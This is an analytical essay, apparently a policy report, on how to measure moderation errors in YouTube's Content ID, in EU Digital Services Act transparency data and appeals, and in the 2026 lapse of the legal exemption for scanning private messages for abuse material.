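Let e be the share of all claims that are wrong, and s the share of wrong claims that users dispute. If all these disputes succeed and no others do, the share of claims released after a dispute is e × s. For 2025 that share is 0.35%, so e = 0.35%/s. YouTube's figures are not enough to determine s, and e depends heavily on it.

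| Share of wrong claims that users dispute | Wrong claims as a share of all claims | Number of wrong claims in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35% | 8.7 million |
| One in ten | 3.5% | 87 million |
| One in a hundred | 35% | 866 million |

The last row is probably too pessimistic, but the published figures cannot exclude it.

Users have several reasons not to dispute a claim. Many do not know that their use is lawful. If a claim only diverts the few cents that a video earns, a dispute may not be worth the time. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* warns of penalties for repeated or malicious abuse of the dispute process. *Appeal a Content ID claim* adds that if the claimant rejects an appeal and files a valid removal request, YouTube will take the video down and give the channel a copyright strike, a formal warning. EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that creators put up with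 wrong claims because they fear losing their channels.

Some users get rid of a claim by changing the video. They can cut out the claimed material, and YouTube still counts the claim as unchallenged. *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users outside the European Economic Area can now also replace the song with an AI-generated instrumental. If the maker of the parody did this, the joke might be ruined and no dispute would appear in the statistics.

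The dispute statistics also leave out errors that YouTube corrects itself. A YouTube team looks for faulty reference files and asks the partner to review them. If the partner does not reply, YouTube deletes the file and releases every claim based on it, whether or not anyone complained.

*Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that the true number of false positives is probably higher than the disputes suggest, because filters are poor at recognising copyright exceptions. The paper infers this from how the software works and does not measure it.

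Other features of the process make errors look more common than they are. A claim that the rightholder fails to defend within 30 days expires, and YouTube counts it as a success for the uploader. Some of those claims may have been correct but not worth defending. YouTube does not separate expired claims from those the rightholder chose to release. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube’s Transparency Report (July 2023 – December 2023)* therefore goes further than the data allow when it describes 2.7 million released claims as abusive, although it too finds concerns about over-blocking unsubstantiated.

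A failed appeal is equally poor evidence that the claim was right. The claimant decides disputes and appeals, and has an interest in the result. Of the 81,833 appeals that failed in the second half of 2023, 84% ended because the uploader cancelled the appeal or the video was gone before any formal removal. An uploader who is sure of the law may still give up to avoid the risk of a strike.

Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes a case outside Content ID in which a company used an automated takedown tool against the musician Samantha Shokin's own recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video, gave her channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped its claim within minutes of a reporter's email. In a table of outcomes, her two rejected appeals would have looked like evidence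 that the removal was correct.

### Tests with known answers

To measure errors directly, an auditor has to know which uploads are lawful without relying on the users or the rightholders. One way is to upload test videos whose legal status is already settled and record what the filter does.

A German music professor named Kaiser ran a small test of YouTube's Content ID in 2018. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads*, his video explaining a project on copyright-free music received a claim within three minutes. The 1962 recording in the background was in the public domain in Germany. He then opened a test account, uploaded excerpts from other copyright-free recordings, including works by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner, and again received claims. His test shows that Content ID repeatedly makes such errors, but a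 handful of classical recordings is not enough to estimate the error rate across the site.

Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, tested the system on a much larger scale by uploading several thousand videos in private mode. Their conference abstract reports that Content ID had an over-enforcement rate of 45% (flagging videos it should have left alone) and an under-enforcement rate of 45% (missing videos it should have flagged). If these are shares of the lawful and the infringing test videos respectively, Content ID flagged 45% of the lawful videos and 55% of the infringing ones. The two error rates then add up to 90%, compared with 100% for a system that flags videos at random.

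Bechtold and colleagues attribute the imbalances in general to YouTube's rules on who may use Content ID, and the over-enforcement to copyright trolls, who claim works they have no right to. They do not blame the matching technology, which they call advanced. Major labels use the system more effectively than independent ones, so their recordings get better protection. The system also ignores differences between countries in what copyright protects. Better software would correct few of these errors, so YouTube would have to check ownership more carefully and open the system to smaller rightholders.

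The audit's 45% is compatible with Keller's 0.005%. Keller's figure is a share of all claims, most of which concern recordings that major companies own. The audit's figure is a rate for works the researchers selected, and a test with many recordings that trolls often claim will produce many wrong flags. A flag can also lead to monetisation or tracking instead of blocking, and the abstract does not count blocks separately. The audit shows that Content ID can make both kinds of error often on some material, but the 45% is not an estimate of how many lawful uploads YouTube blocks.

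Neither test gives an error rate for parody or quotation, where the legal conflict is sharpest. An auditor could make pairs of videos like the parody and the holiday video, with the same 40 seconds of a song in both. Several copyright lawyers would independently judge each video under each country's law, and the auditor would drop any they disagreed on. The auditor would then record whether YouTube blocked, monetised or tracked each video in each country. If YouTube treated both videos in nearly every pair alike, the filter would be ignoring context. Dropping the disputed videos would make the test easier than real life, so the platform would find it hard to excuse any remaining errors.

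Test uploads cannot show how common each kind of video is on the site. Finding that out requires lawyers to assess a random sample of real decisions. Outsiders can collect part of the evidence, as Gray and Suzor (2020) did when they used machine learning to study copyright enforcement on YouTube. But outsiders cannot tell from a video's disappearance alone whether the video was lawful, and they cannot watch what YouTube has blocked.

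YouTube could draw such a sample, and it would not have to be large. Among 2,000 randomly chosen blocks, lawyers should find about one wrongful block if the true rate is 0.05%, about ten if it is 0.5%, and about 100 if it is 5%. Chance could make the first two results hard to tell apart, but the third would be clearly different from both. A second sample, of monetised claims, would show how often lawful users lose their income.

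## Finding what gives way under the Digital Services Act

YouTube chooses most of what it publishes about Content ID, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the largest platforms less choice about what they publish on content moderation in general. They must file a record of every restriction, publish totals and error rates twice a year, report the results of appeals, assess their own risks and pay for an outside audit. An analyst can compare these documents, and a mismatch between them may reveal an undeclared trade-off.

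Suppose a user posts a screenshot of a racist insult that a stranger sent her, with a comment condemning it. Another user reports the post as illegal hate speech, and the platform has to decide what to do.

### The duties in one decision

The report is a notice under Article 16. The platform must decide on it in a timely, diligent, objective and non-arbitrary way and tell the sender the result. If a diligent reader could see from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the post is illegal, the platform has actual knowledge and can lose its liability protection by leaving the post up. Under Article 22, platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are organisations that have expertise in illegal content and approval from a national authority.

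The platform may also check the post against its own terms and conditions. These can ban far more than the law does, but Article 14 requires the platform to consider the author's freedom of expression when it enforces them. A rule that bans slurs even in quotations would be quick to apply and would remove this post.

If the platform removes the post, Article 17 entitles the author to a statement of reasons. The statement must name the law or house rule the platform relied on, explain why the post breaks it, and disclose any use of automation. The reasons must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026) note in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* that the DSA provides no benchmark for this standard.

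Article 20 lets a post's author complain to the platform about its removal, and lets the person who sent the notice complain about a decision to leave the post up. A human has to be involved in handling either complaint.

Articles 34 and 35 require the largest services to assess and reduce systemic risks every year, including both illegal content and harm to free expression. Moderation can harm free expression by removing too much or too little. In its second yearly report on systemic risks, the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, describes automated systems that misread context and remove lawful posts. It also describes women in public life whom harassment silences when moderation fails.

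A moderator with enough time and legal knowledge could satisfy all these duties. But the platform has a queue of reports from 27 countries with different hate-speech laws, so it has to save effort somewhere. A moderator can name a house rule in seconds, but needs to know the national law to explain why a post is illegal. A vague explanation also has few consequences for the platform, because neither the rightholder nor the regulator from the earlier sections loses anything when an author receives one. On that reasoning, we would expect legal explanations to be among the first things to give way.

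### Removals without a legal ground

Under Article 24(5), platforms must send their statements of reasons "without undue delay" to a public database run by the Commission. The records leave out the content to protect privacy. Platforms also publish transparency reports with totals, which have had to follow a common template since 1 July 2025.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checks the two sources against each other using the first reports in the new format. It covers all 630 million statements that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube filed for the second half of 2025, and compares user numbers, filing delays, the use of automation, decisions the platforms took on their own initiative, and decisions that followed notices.

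Most of the eight platforms recorded no own-initiative decisions on grounds of illegality in either source. Facebook and Instagram were the main exceptions, yet own-initiative decisions under house rules made up more than 99.8% of what each filed. LinkedIn and Pinterest state that when content breaks both the law and their own rules, they file it under the rules. Snapchat and TikTok state that all their own-initiative decisions rest on house rules, although TikTok filed just over a hundred on grounds of illegality. X states that it takes no own-initiative measures on grounds of illegality.

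Despite these zeros, the platforms are removing illegal content and recording it as something else. The European Board for Digital Services reports that large services check content against known child abuse images, which are illegal throughout the EU.

Citing a house rule instead of the law does not clearly breach Article 17. A platform that applied a house rule and names it has described its decision correctly, and it must explain why it considers the content illegal only if it relied on the law. A platform that always relies on its own rules can therefore avoid giving legal explanations. The user who posted the screenshot learns that she broke a policy on hateful conduct but not whether anyone thinks she broke the law, so she has no legal reasoning to dispute.

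The practice also hides over-blocking. If the house rule bans all slurs, removing the screenshot follows the rule even though the post is lawful, so an error rate measured against house rules won't count the removal as an error. Article 14 still protects the author, but the record doesn't show whether the platform gave her freedom of expression any weight.

One innocent explanation is that a global platform can train its moderators on a single rulebook that is stricter than most national laws, and once a post breaks the rulebook, nobody needs to check Austrian or Portuguese law. This is faster and probably more consistent, and the platform avoids calling a user a lawbreaker without a court's decision. Ranucci and colleagues cite an earlier study that similarly found contractual grounds easier to invoke than laws that vary between member states.

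Having a single rulebook explains why platforms decide cases under their own rules, but not why they don't record when the content is also illegal. The database has a field for this, but only Snapchat used it systematically, in 28.9% of cases. The other platforms could presumably do the same with little effort, at least for obvious material such as known abuse images.

The database's design adds to the vagueness. Every statement must carry one of 17 categories, including "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Ranucci and colleagues point out that every breach of a specific rule is also a breach of the terms, so both the specific category and this catch-all are accurate, and platforms have no rule for choosing between them. The catch-all also has subcategories for nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with the category for protecting minors. Snapchat used the catch-all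 for 93% of its statements.

They also had a language model sort the rules of 31 services into the 17 categories, and 21% of its assignments went to the catch-all. This is weaker evidence, because a human reader agreed with only about 30% of the model's assignments to the specific categories.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) notes that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms, a figure the Commission often repeats. The database does not show how much of the removed content was illegal, so the figure does not mean that only 1% was.

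### Counts that disagree

The database and the transparency reports should contain the same decisions. The table shows how many millions of own-initiative decisions under house rules Trujillo and colleagues found in each.

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
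| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| X | none | 20.87 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.98 | 48.25 |

The numbers of decisions in the reports and the database nearly match for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising side. Snapchat and LinkedIn reported almost 30 times as many decisions as they filed in the database, and YouTube reported nearly 180 times as many for user content. In total, the reports contain about 169 million more decisions than the database, and TikTok accounts for more than half of the difference.

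X filed only 220,000 statements, all about illegal content. Nearly all of them concern synthetic media, and nearly all record a decision made without automation on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues call this implausible. None of the 20.87 million house-rule decisions in X's report are in the database. X may have sent reasons to each user, since filing a statement in the database and sending one to the user are separate steps, but nobody outside the company can check.

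The figures for notices also differ between the database and the platforms' reports. Snapchat filed 1.76 million decisions in the database as responses to Article 16 notices but included only 2,961 in its report. X included 388,095 in its report and filed none in the database. These differences matter legally because a notice is an allegation of illegality, and a platform that receives one can lose its protection from liability. If platforms count ordinary complaints about rule-breaking as Article 16 notices in one source but not the other, no one can calculate how often they act on allegations of illegality.

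Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no statements as fully automated. Users rely on that mark to learn whether a person was involved. Some platforms also filed late. X filed nothing on 52 days and typically took a month to file a decision. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days and typically took two and a half weeks. LinkedIn filed every day with almost no delay.

Even the user numbers have problems. YouTube's report lists 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million inhabitants. Dividing removals by users to compare countries would therefore give a misleadingly low removal rate for the Netherlands.

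Trujillo and colleagues stress that these mismatches could come from errors, different ways of counting, separate reporting teams or different readings of the law, and that the data do not show which source is more accurate. At X, whose transparency report was much better than its database filings, they suspect that independent teams prepared the two. Comparing the sources also cannot reveal a decision that is missing from both.

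The European Commission discussed inconsistencies between the two sources with platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*. The document records a commitment to better data but no deadline.

### Error rates in the new reports

The DSA requires only "indicators" of accuracy, but the common template requires both precision and recall. Trujillo and colleagues collected the platforms' own figures.

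| Platform | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (user content) | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Taken literally, Facebook's figures mean that its system seldom removes content its rules allow but misses almost half of what they forbid. This fits Meta's January 2025 announcement that it would require more confidence before removing posts, although figures for one half-year cannot show a change. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 100% after rounding, so a reader who saw only that number would not know that the system misses anything.

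YouTube's recall for user content is so low that it probably measures something different from the other platforms' figures. A filter that caught only 15 in every 10,000 violations would hardly be worth running. Platforms also choose their own test data, so even the more plausible figures are a poor basis for ranking the platforms.

An auditor can still check a platform's error rate against its appeals. TikTok's precision implies that 2.4% of flagged items did not break its rules, which would be about 6.2 million of the 259 million own-initiative decisions in its report. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's blog analysis of the official data, finds that TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of the 15.4 million complaints it decided in the same half-year, or about 7.1 million. TikTok therefore reversed more decisions than its precision implies were wrong, even without counting people who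 were wrongly restricted and did not complain.

The precision figure describes automated systems, while complaints can also concern human decisions, older decisions and refusals to act on a notice. TikTok may also restore some posts that it still considers violations. But if these reasons explain the gap between the two figures, TikTok could show it by publishing reversals of automated removals separately.

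An average can also hide poor performance in small languages, so the DSA requires very large platforms to break accuracy down by official EU language. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, Pinterest covered none, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content, which is reasonable for a photo service. But country figures don't show a Hungarian speaker in Romania how well the software handles Hungarian.

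### Fifty million reversals

In February 2026, the Commission announced that users had appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms themselves since the DSA began to apply, and that platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them (30%). Maynard calculates a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when very large platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed outcomes. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

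The Commission treats the reversals as proof that redress works. Stieffatre reports in *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* that the Commission now has figures to support its reply to American critics that the DSA is not a censorship tool. But the news site Electron Libre concludes from the same data that the DSA has made automatic moderation stricter.

The favourable reading is partly right, because many of those 50 million posts and accounts would have stayed restricted without a free complaint procedure. But the total, like YouTube's dispute figures, leaves out wrongful restrictions that users did not complain about. A platform could double its wrongful removals and, if the affected users complained at the same rate as before, report twice as many reversals and call that a success.

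The critical reading has the same problem in the other direction. People complain mainly when they think they have a good case, so a 30% reversal rate among complaints does not mean that 30% of all removals were wrong. A count of reversals also cannot show that the DSA made moderation stricter without comparable figures from before the Act. Some of the 50 million may also have corrected under-blocking, after people complained that the platform had rejected their notices.

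Reversals don't always correct a mistake, either. SHEIN reversed its decision in 93.5% of complaints and Google Shopping in 90.3%. Many of those first decisions may have been wrong, but a marketplace may also restore a product after the seller supplies a missing safety certificate, in which case the removal was right at the time.

As with Content ID, estimating the true error rate from reversals requires knowing what share of wronged users complain. TikTok's 7.1 million reversals equal 2.8% of its own-initiative decisions, but if only one in ten of the people it wrongly restricted got a reversal, the error rate would be 28%. Both readings could then be true, because the complaint procedure would help millions of people even though first decisions had wrongly restricted many more.

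Platforms also influence who complains. Article 23 requires them to suspend handling complaints from people who often submit manifestly unfounded ones, and to do the same for notices. Maynard counts 1,654,304 suspensions for unfounded complaints in the half-year and 438 for unfounded notices. YouTube imposed 1,516,915 of the complaint suspensions, more than one for every five complaints it decided, and reversed only 9.6% of its decisions. Many of those complaints may have been spam. Still, people whose posts were removed risk losing the right to complain, and people who send false notices face almost no risk of suspension. In the earlier section's cost model, this difference pushes platforms towards removal.

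### Out-of-court results

A user who loses the internal complaint, or skips it, can go to a certified out-of-court body under Article 21. The platform pays most of the cost and must engage in good faith, but it does not have to follow the decision. Few users take this route. Maynard found 14,989 disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome.

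The published success rates range from 52% to 88%:

| Disputes counted | Number decided | Against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 (European Commission) | over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| All very large platforms, second half of 2025 (Maynard) | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026, content reviewed | 2,907 | 59% |
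| Appeals Centre Europe, same period, all decisions | 10,285 | 88% |

The last two rows suggest why the rates differ so much. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains that if a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. It did so in 72% of its decisions, mostly about suspended accounts. A default does not show whether the platform's original decision was right. In the fewer than 150 suspended-account cases where the centre did see the content, it sided with the user only 35% of the time. Maynard wonders whether the 85.5% reflects stronger cases or an overly generous self-review, but defaults probably explain much of it.

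Appeals Centre Europe also publishes results for both kinds of error. It overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave reported content up. For hate speech, it overturned 45% of 77 removals and 70% of 1,433 decisions to leave content up. Platforms therefore often made both kinds of error on the same subject, which a different threshold would not have fixed.

The two samples do not establish that platforms remove too little hate speech overall, because they contain only cases that somebody chose to pursue. Organisations as well as individuals submit disputes about content left up, and they can select clear examples. The centre also judges decisions by the platform's own rules, interpreted in the light of human rights, and does not take disputes about illegality as such, so a post that should have been removed by that standard may still be lawful.

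Winning a dispute does not always change how a platform treats the content. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports results from User Rights, a Berlin dispute settlement body where some of them work. TikTok's handling of the content ended up in line with the body's recommendation in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Fewer than 7% of complainants at Meta got the result they wanted. User Rights has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more, but presentation alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the two companies.

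### Risk assessments and audits

The yearly risk assessment is the natural place to declare a trade-off. Article 35 requires a service to consider how its safety measures affect fundamental rights, so a service that lowers its threshold for removing hate speech could state in the assessment how many lawful posts it expects to remove as a result. Under Article 37, the service pays for an independent auditor to check its compliance. Article 42 requires the service to publish the assessment and the audit afterwards, though it may remove confidential parts.

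Services do acknowledge the tension. The European Board for Digital Services quotes Facebook's 2025 assessment, which lists over-enforcement and failure to remove violating content among the threats to expression, along with "the inherent difficulty in balancing freedom of expression and safety concerns". The passage shows that Facebook makes a trade-off, but not where it has set the balance. The Board describes the measures that services report without singling out any as good practice, so it offers no model of how to declare a trade-off well.

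The 2026 risk reports are still coming out. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, searched the filings available by 1 December and found that child safety and generative AI dominate. Many of the reported details are counts of activity. TikTok reports that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether that was all the synthetic video on the service. Without the total, nobody can work out how many videos TikTok missed, and the count does not show how many labels were wrong.

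The clearest openly stated trade-off described is Pornhub's refusal to check all visitors' ages, partly on privacy grounds. Its auditor rejected that position and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year. Other services may conclude that if they state such a choice plainly, an auditor can mark them down for it.

Leaving a risk out of its assessment can also put a service in breach. On 6 November 2026, the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok over its main feed, which can show a user one video after another about sadness or body image. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission considers that TikTok failed to assess adequately how its recommendation system creates or worsens this risk, which would breach Article 34. It also considers that TikTok failed to reduce the risk, which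 would breach Article 35. These duties are separate, so a service can be in breach for a poor assessment however well its safety measures work.

Comparing a service's assessments from one year to the next can reveal a change of balance that it never announced. In the 2025 round, according to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*, Meta softened its language on enforcement and moved hate speech into broader categories while continuing to stress free expression. The civil-society report *From First to Second Iteration*, from Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress that year in how services dealt with risks to elections and public debate.

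An analyst can also test a platform's risk assessment against the database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) does this for the European elections of June 2024. Of the eight large social platforms, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had described the most extensive election measures in their risk assessments. The paper examines 1.58 billion statements of reasons from before, during and after the election period and finds no meaningful change in reported moderation. Either the measures made little difference to enforcement or the database's categories are too coarse to show the difference they made.

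Outsiders may not see everything that regulators see. The Commission relied on a general presumption of secrecy to refuse access to one risk assessment without examining the document, and the European Ombudsman found maladministration.

### An auditor's checklist

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking platforms in two steps. First, the auditor uses the database to recalculate the totals in a transparency report, matching its dates, content types and categories, and flags any differences. Anyone can do this, because both sources are public. The auditor then obtains the moderated posts from the platform, works out what each statement of reasons should have contained, and compares that with what the platform filed. This second step depends on Article 40, which gives regulators and approved researchers access to internal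 data, though researchers have complained of slow and vague replies.

The table lists signs to look for in the first step. For each sign, it gives an explanation that would clear the platform and the data that could settle the matter in the second step.

| Sign in the public records | Innocent explanation | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Almost every decision cites house rules, and the field for illegal content is empty | Moderators apply one global rulebook first | A random sample of removed posts, for lawyers to judge under national law |
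| The catch-all category dominates | The database's categories overlap | The exact rule applied to each sampled post |
| The database and the report differ several times over | The two teams count different things | Both definitions, and the raw log for one week |
| The platform gives accuracy or precision but no recall | It has never checked a sample of what it leaves up | Labelled samples of removed and untouched posts |
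| One appeal total covers both authors and people who sent notices | Both use the same form | Separate reversal rates |
| Reversals exceed the errors that precision implies | Many reversals concern human decisions or new evidence | The recorded reason for each sampled reversal |
| The platform suspends many complainants and hardly anyone who sends notices | Most of the complaints were spam | A sample of complaints from suspended users |
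| The risk assessment counts removals but gives no threshold or expected errors | Publishing a threshold would help people evade the filter | Past thresholds, and who approved each change |

Separating the two kinds of appeal is feasible, because Automattic, which owns Tumblr, already uses separate tables to report appeals from users and appeals from people who sent notices.

A sign is stronger evidence when the platform could easily fix the problem behind it and has not. X may need months to repair its filing system, but a platform that removes a known abuse image could mark it as illegal today. Several signs at one platform are also stronger evidence if they agree. Vague grounds, a high reversal rate and many suspended complainants would together suggest that authors' rights are giving way. Low recall and many successful complaints about content left up would suggest the opposite.

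The sample in the table's first row would help most in settling the dispute over legal reasons. Suppose lawyers examined 1,000 posts that a platform had removed for hateful conduct and found 300 clearly illegal, 500 clearly lawful and 200 doubtful. The platform could have given legal reasons for removing the 300 without much difficulty. House rules may be stricter than the law, so removing the 500 would not automatically be wrongful, but the platform would have to show under Article 14 that it had considered the authors' freedom of expression. If it had no record of doing so for the screenshot or any post like it, the auditor would have found an undeclared trade-off.

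## Choosing openly when two laws collide: message scanning and age checks

Some conflicts remain even after an operator has bought a better classifier, hired more reviewers and asked users for the missing facts. The operator must then decide which law to follow and whether to tell anyone. It can obey one law and say openly that it is not fully obeying the other, withdraw the feature that causes the conflict, leave the country, go to court, or ask a regulator. Companies have tried each of these in recent years.

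### The five options

When a company openly announces its choice, users and regulators can contest it. Users can also switch services, and a court can rule on the conduct the company admits. But the announcement is also clear evidence that the breach was intentional, which Article 83 of the GDPR requires a regulator to consider when setting a fine. Article 83 also requires the regulator to consider how it learned of the breach, so a company that reports itself may offset part of any increase in the fine.

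Withdrawing the feature usually ends the breach at once, but the people it protected lose out. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new UK users its strongest encryption for cloud backups, after the British government had reportedly ordered it to provide access to such data. This hurt customers who wanted that encryption. When a messaging service stops scanning for abuse images, the children in those images lose protection.

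A company that leaves a country breaks neither law there and puts pressure on the legislature. In June 2025, Pornhub's owner, Aylo, suspended access to the site in France to protest a requirement to check visitors' ages. Aylo lost its French revenue, and visitors could move to sites that didn't check ages. The threat to leave also has little influence unless many people would miss the service.

A court can give a binding answer, but rarely in time. The Court of Justice of the EU interprets the law when a national judge refers a question from a real dispute, so someone normally has to sue or be fined first. Meanwhile, the company must decide how to act, and the ruling may leave it with a stricter duty than the one it feared.

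Asking a regulator is cheaper. Article 36 of the GDPR requires a company to consult its privacy regulator before any processing that would remain highly risky despite safeguards, and the regulator has up to 14 weeks to give written advice. The request is good evidence that the company acted diligently. But the advice does not bind a court or the authority that enforces the competing law, and a public body may decline to answer, as the European Commission did in April 2026.

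### Two lapses in the law on message scanning

Until 21 December 2020, the ePrivacy Directive's confidentiality rules did not cover messaging apps or webmail, so these services could scan private messages for child abuse material as long as they complied with the GDPR. On that date, a new definition of "electronic communications service" brought these services under the directive, and no exemption for scanning was in place.

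Facebook suspended its scanning of messages in the EU, while companies including Google and Microsoft continued, according to heise online's *Chat control*. *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), puts the resulting fall in reports for EU countries at about 58%. NCMEC is the American clearing house that collects companies' reports of abuse material and passes them to police forces. The fall happened within 18 weeks, according to *EU Failure on Child Safety*, a campaign page from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and catalogues abuse images.

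The 58% fall in reports mostly reflects one company's decision to stop scanning, though child-safety groups cite it as a measure of the harm caused by legal uncertainty. Facebook sent about 20 million of the roughly 21 million reports that NCMEC received from companies worldwide in 2020. If Google and Microsoft had stopped scanning and Facebook had continued, the same change in the law might hardly have shown up in the statistics. The figure also counts reports, and many reports can concern copies of one image.

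A temporary exemption from the directive made voluntary scanning lawful again in August 2021, and legislators later extended it to 3 April 2026. The Commission proposed extending it by two more years. *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, reports that negotiations broke down on 26 March, when the Parliament voted against the extension. The exemption lapsed a week later.

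This time the largest companies, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap, announced together on 4 April that they would continue scanning voluntarily. Manaud reports in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue* that the Commission, asked three days later whether this was legal, declined to comment but said that children's protection "should not be subject to autonomous business decisions by companies".

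| | First gap | Second gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 21 December 2020 to 2 August 2021 | 3 April to 31 July 2026 |
| Cause | A new definition brought messaging under the directive | Legislators failed to extend the exemption |
| Facebook (now Meta) | Stopped scanning messages in the EU | Announced that it would continue |
| Google and Microsoft | Continued | Announced that they would continue |
| Evidence of the effect | Reports for EU countries fell by about 58% | Tips to German police stayed above 10,000 a month |

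In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, Meister (2026) found in June that the lapse had made no difference to the number of tips reaching Germany's federal police, though officials had expected it would. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* had reported in March that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, was gravely concerned about the lapse.

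The EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, gives a much more alarming number in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, which says that as many as 55,000 reports were being missed every day. That would be about 20 million a year, roughly what NCMEC received worldwide in 2024. A loss on that scale in the EU alone is not credible when four of the biggest sources of reports were still scanning.

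The German figure covers only one country and probably includes tips about public posts, which companies could lawfully scan throughout. Smaller services may also have stopped scanning without visibly changing the total. NCMEC publishes its reports by country and half-year, and its count for April to June 2026 would be a better test. Still, the two gaps together suggest that the number of reports depends more on what a few companies decide to do without an exemption than on whether one exists.

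We can only infer why Meta decided differently the second time, but the cost model from the earlier section on penalties offers one explanation. In 2026, three other large companies made the same choice as Meta, and four European commissioners had just publicly criticised the Parliament for letting the exemption lapse. A regulator that fined Meta for finding abuse images would have had little political support. Most people whose messages Meta scanned could not tell, so few were likely to complain. If Meta had stopped scanning, it would have faced immediate criticism from child-protection groups, 247 of which had signed a joint statement.

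### Whether the scanning was lawful

The four companies' announcement said openly what they would do but not which law they might be breaking. They criticised the EU's "irresponsible failure" to provide legal certainty, which implied that the law was unclear. An industry source quoted by heise online called the situation "cloudy". *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone' to continue scanning* (Tar, 2026) reported that lawyers saw a grey area and a growing risk of legal challenges. But heise online also quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that without a legal basis, companies were no longer permitted to search private communications proactively.

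When the European Parliament and Council of the EU restored the exemption in their *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), they stated in Recital 14 that, since December 2020, companies can no longer rely on the GDPR alone to justify voluntary scanning. They need either an EU exemption or a national law that limits the confidentiality of messages for this purpose. Recital 17 adds that not every member state has passed such a law. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. On this reading, scanning during the gap was unlawful wherever national law made no exception, and the main uncertainty was which countries had no exception.

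As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have penalised any of the four companies. The new regulation has no article covering the 17 weeks between the two exemptions, so a user could in principle still bring a claim over a message that a company scanned in May.

### The restored exemption and the talks on a permanent law

On 9 July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject the new exemption and 276 to keep it, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 2nd reading* (2026). The exemption still passed because rejection at second reading required an absolute majority of all members, which was 360. Members did reach a majority for excluding encrypted messages. The Council approved the result on 23 July. The exemption took effect on 31 July and expires on 3 April 2028.

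Scanning under the exemption is voluntary and comes with conditions. A company must use the least intrusive technology available and keep errors as low as possible. A person must confirm any newly discovered image or suspected grooming before the company reports it, but matches with known images don't need human confirmation. As a condition of scanning unencrypted messages, EU law now also requires the company to tell users clearly and prominently that it is relying on the exemption, how the scanning works and how it affects the confidentiality of their messages.

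Companies must publish their first reports within six months, including the number and rate of false positives. The regulation does not require them to report recall, so the reports may show how often scanning flags innocent people but not how much abuse material it misses. The omission is understandable, because measuring recall would require people to read a sample of private messages that no software had flagged.

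The exemption also removes only one of two obstacles. Under Recital 14, it provides no legal basis for handling the data, so a company still has to find one in the GDPR. Companies must now also consult their privacy regulator. A company that was already using a scanning tool without having done so had one month to start the consultation, and may keep scanning for eight months without having completed it.

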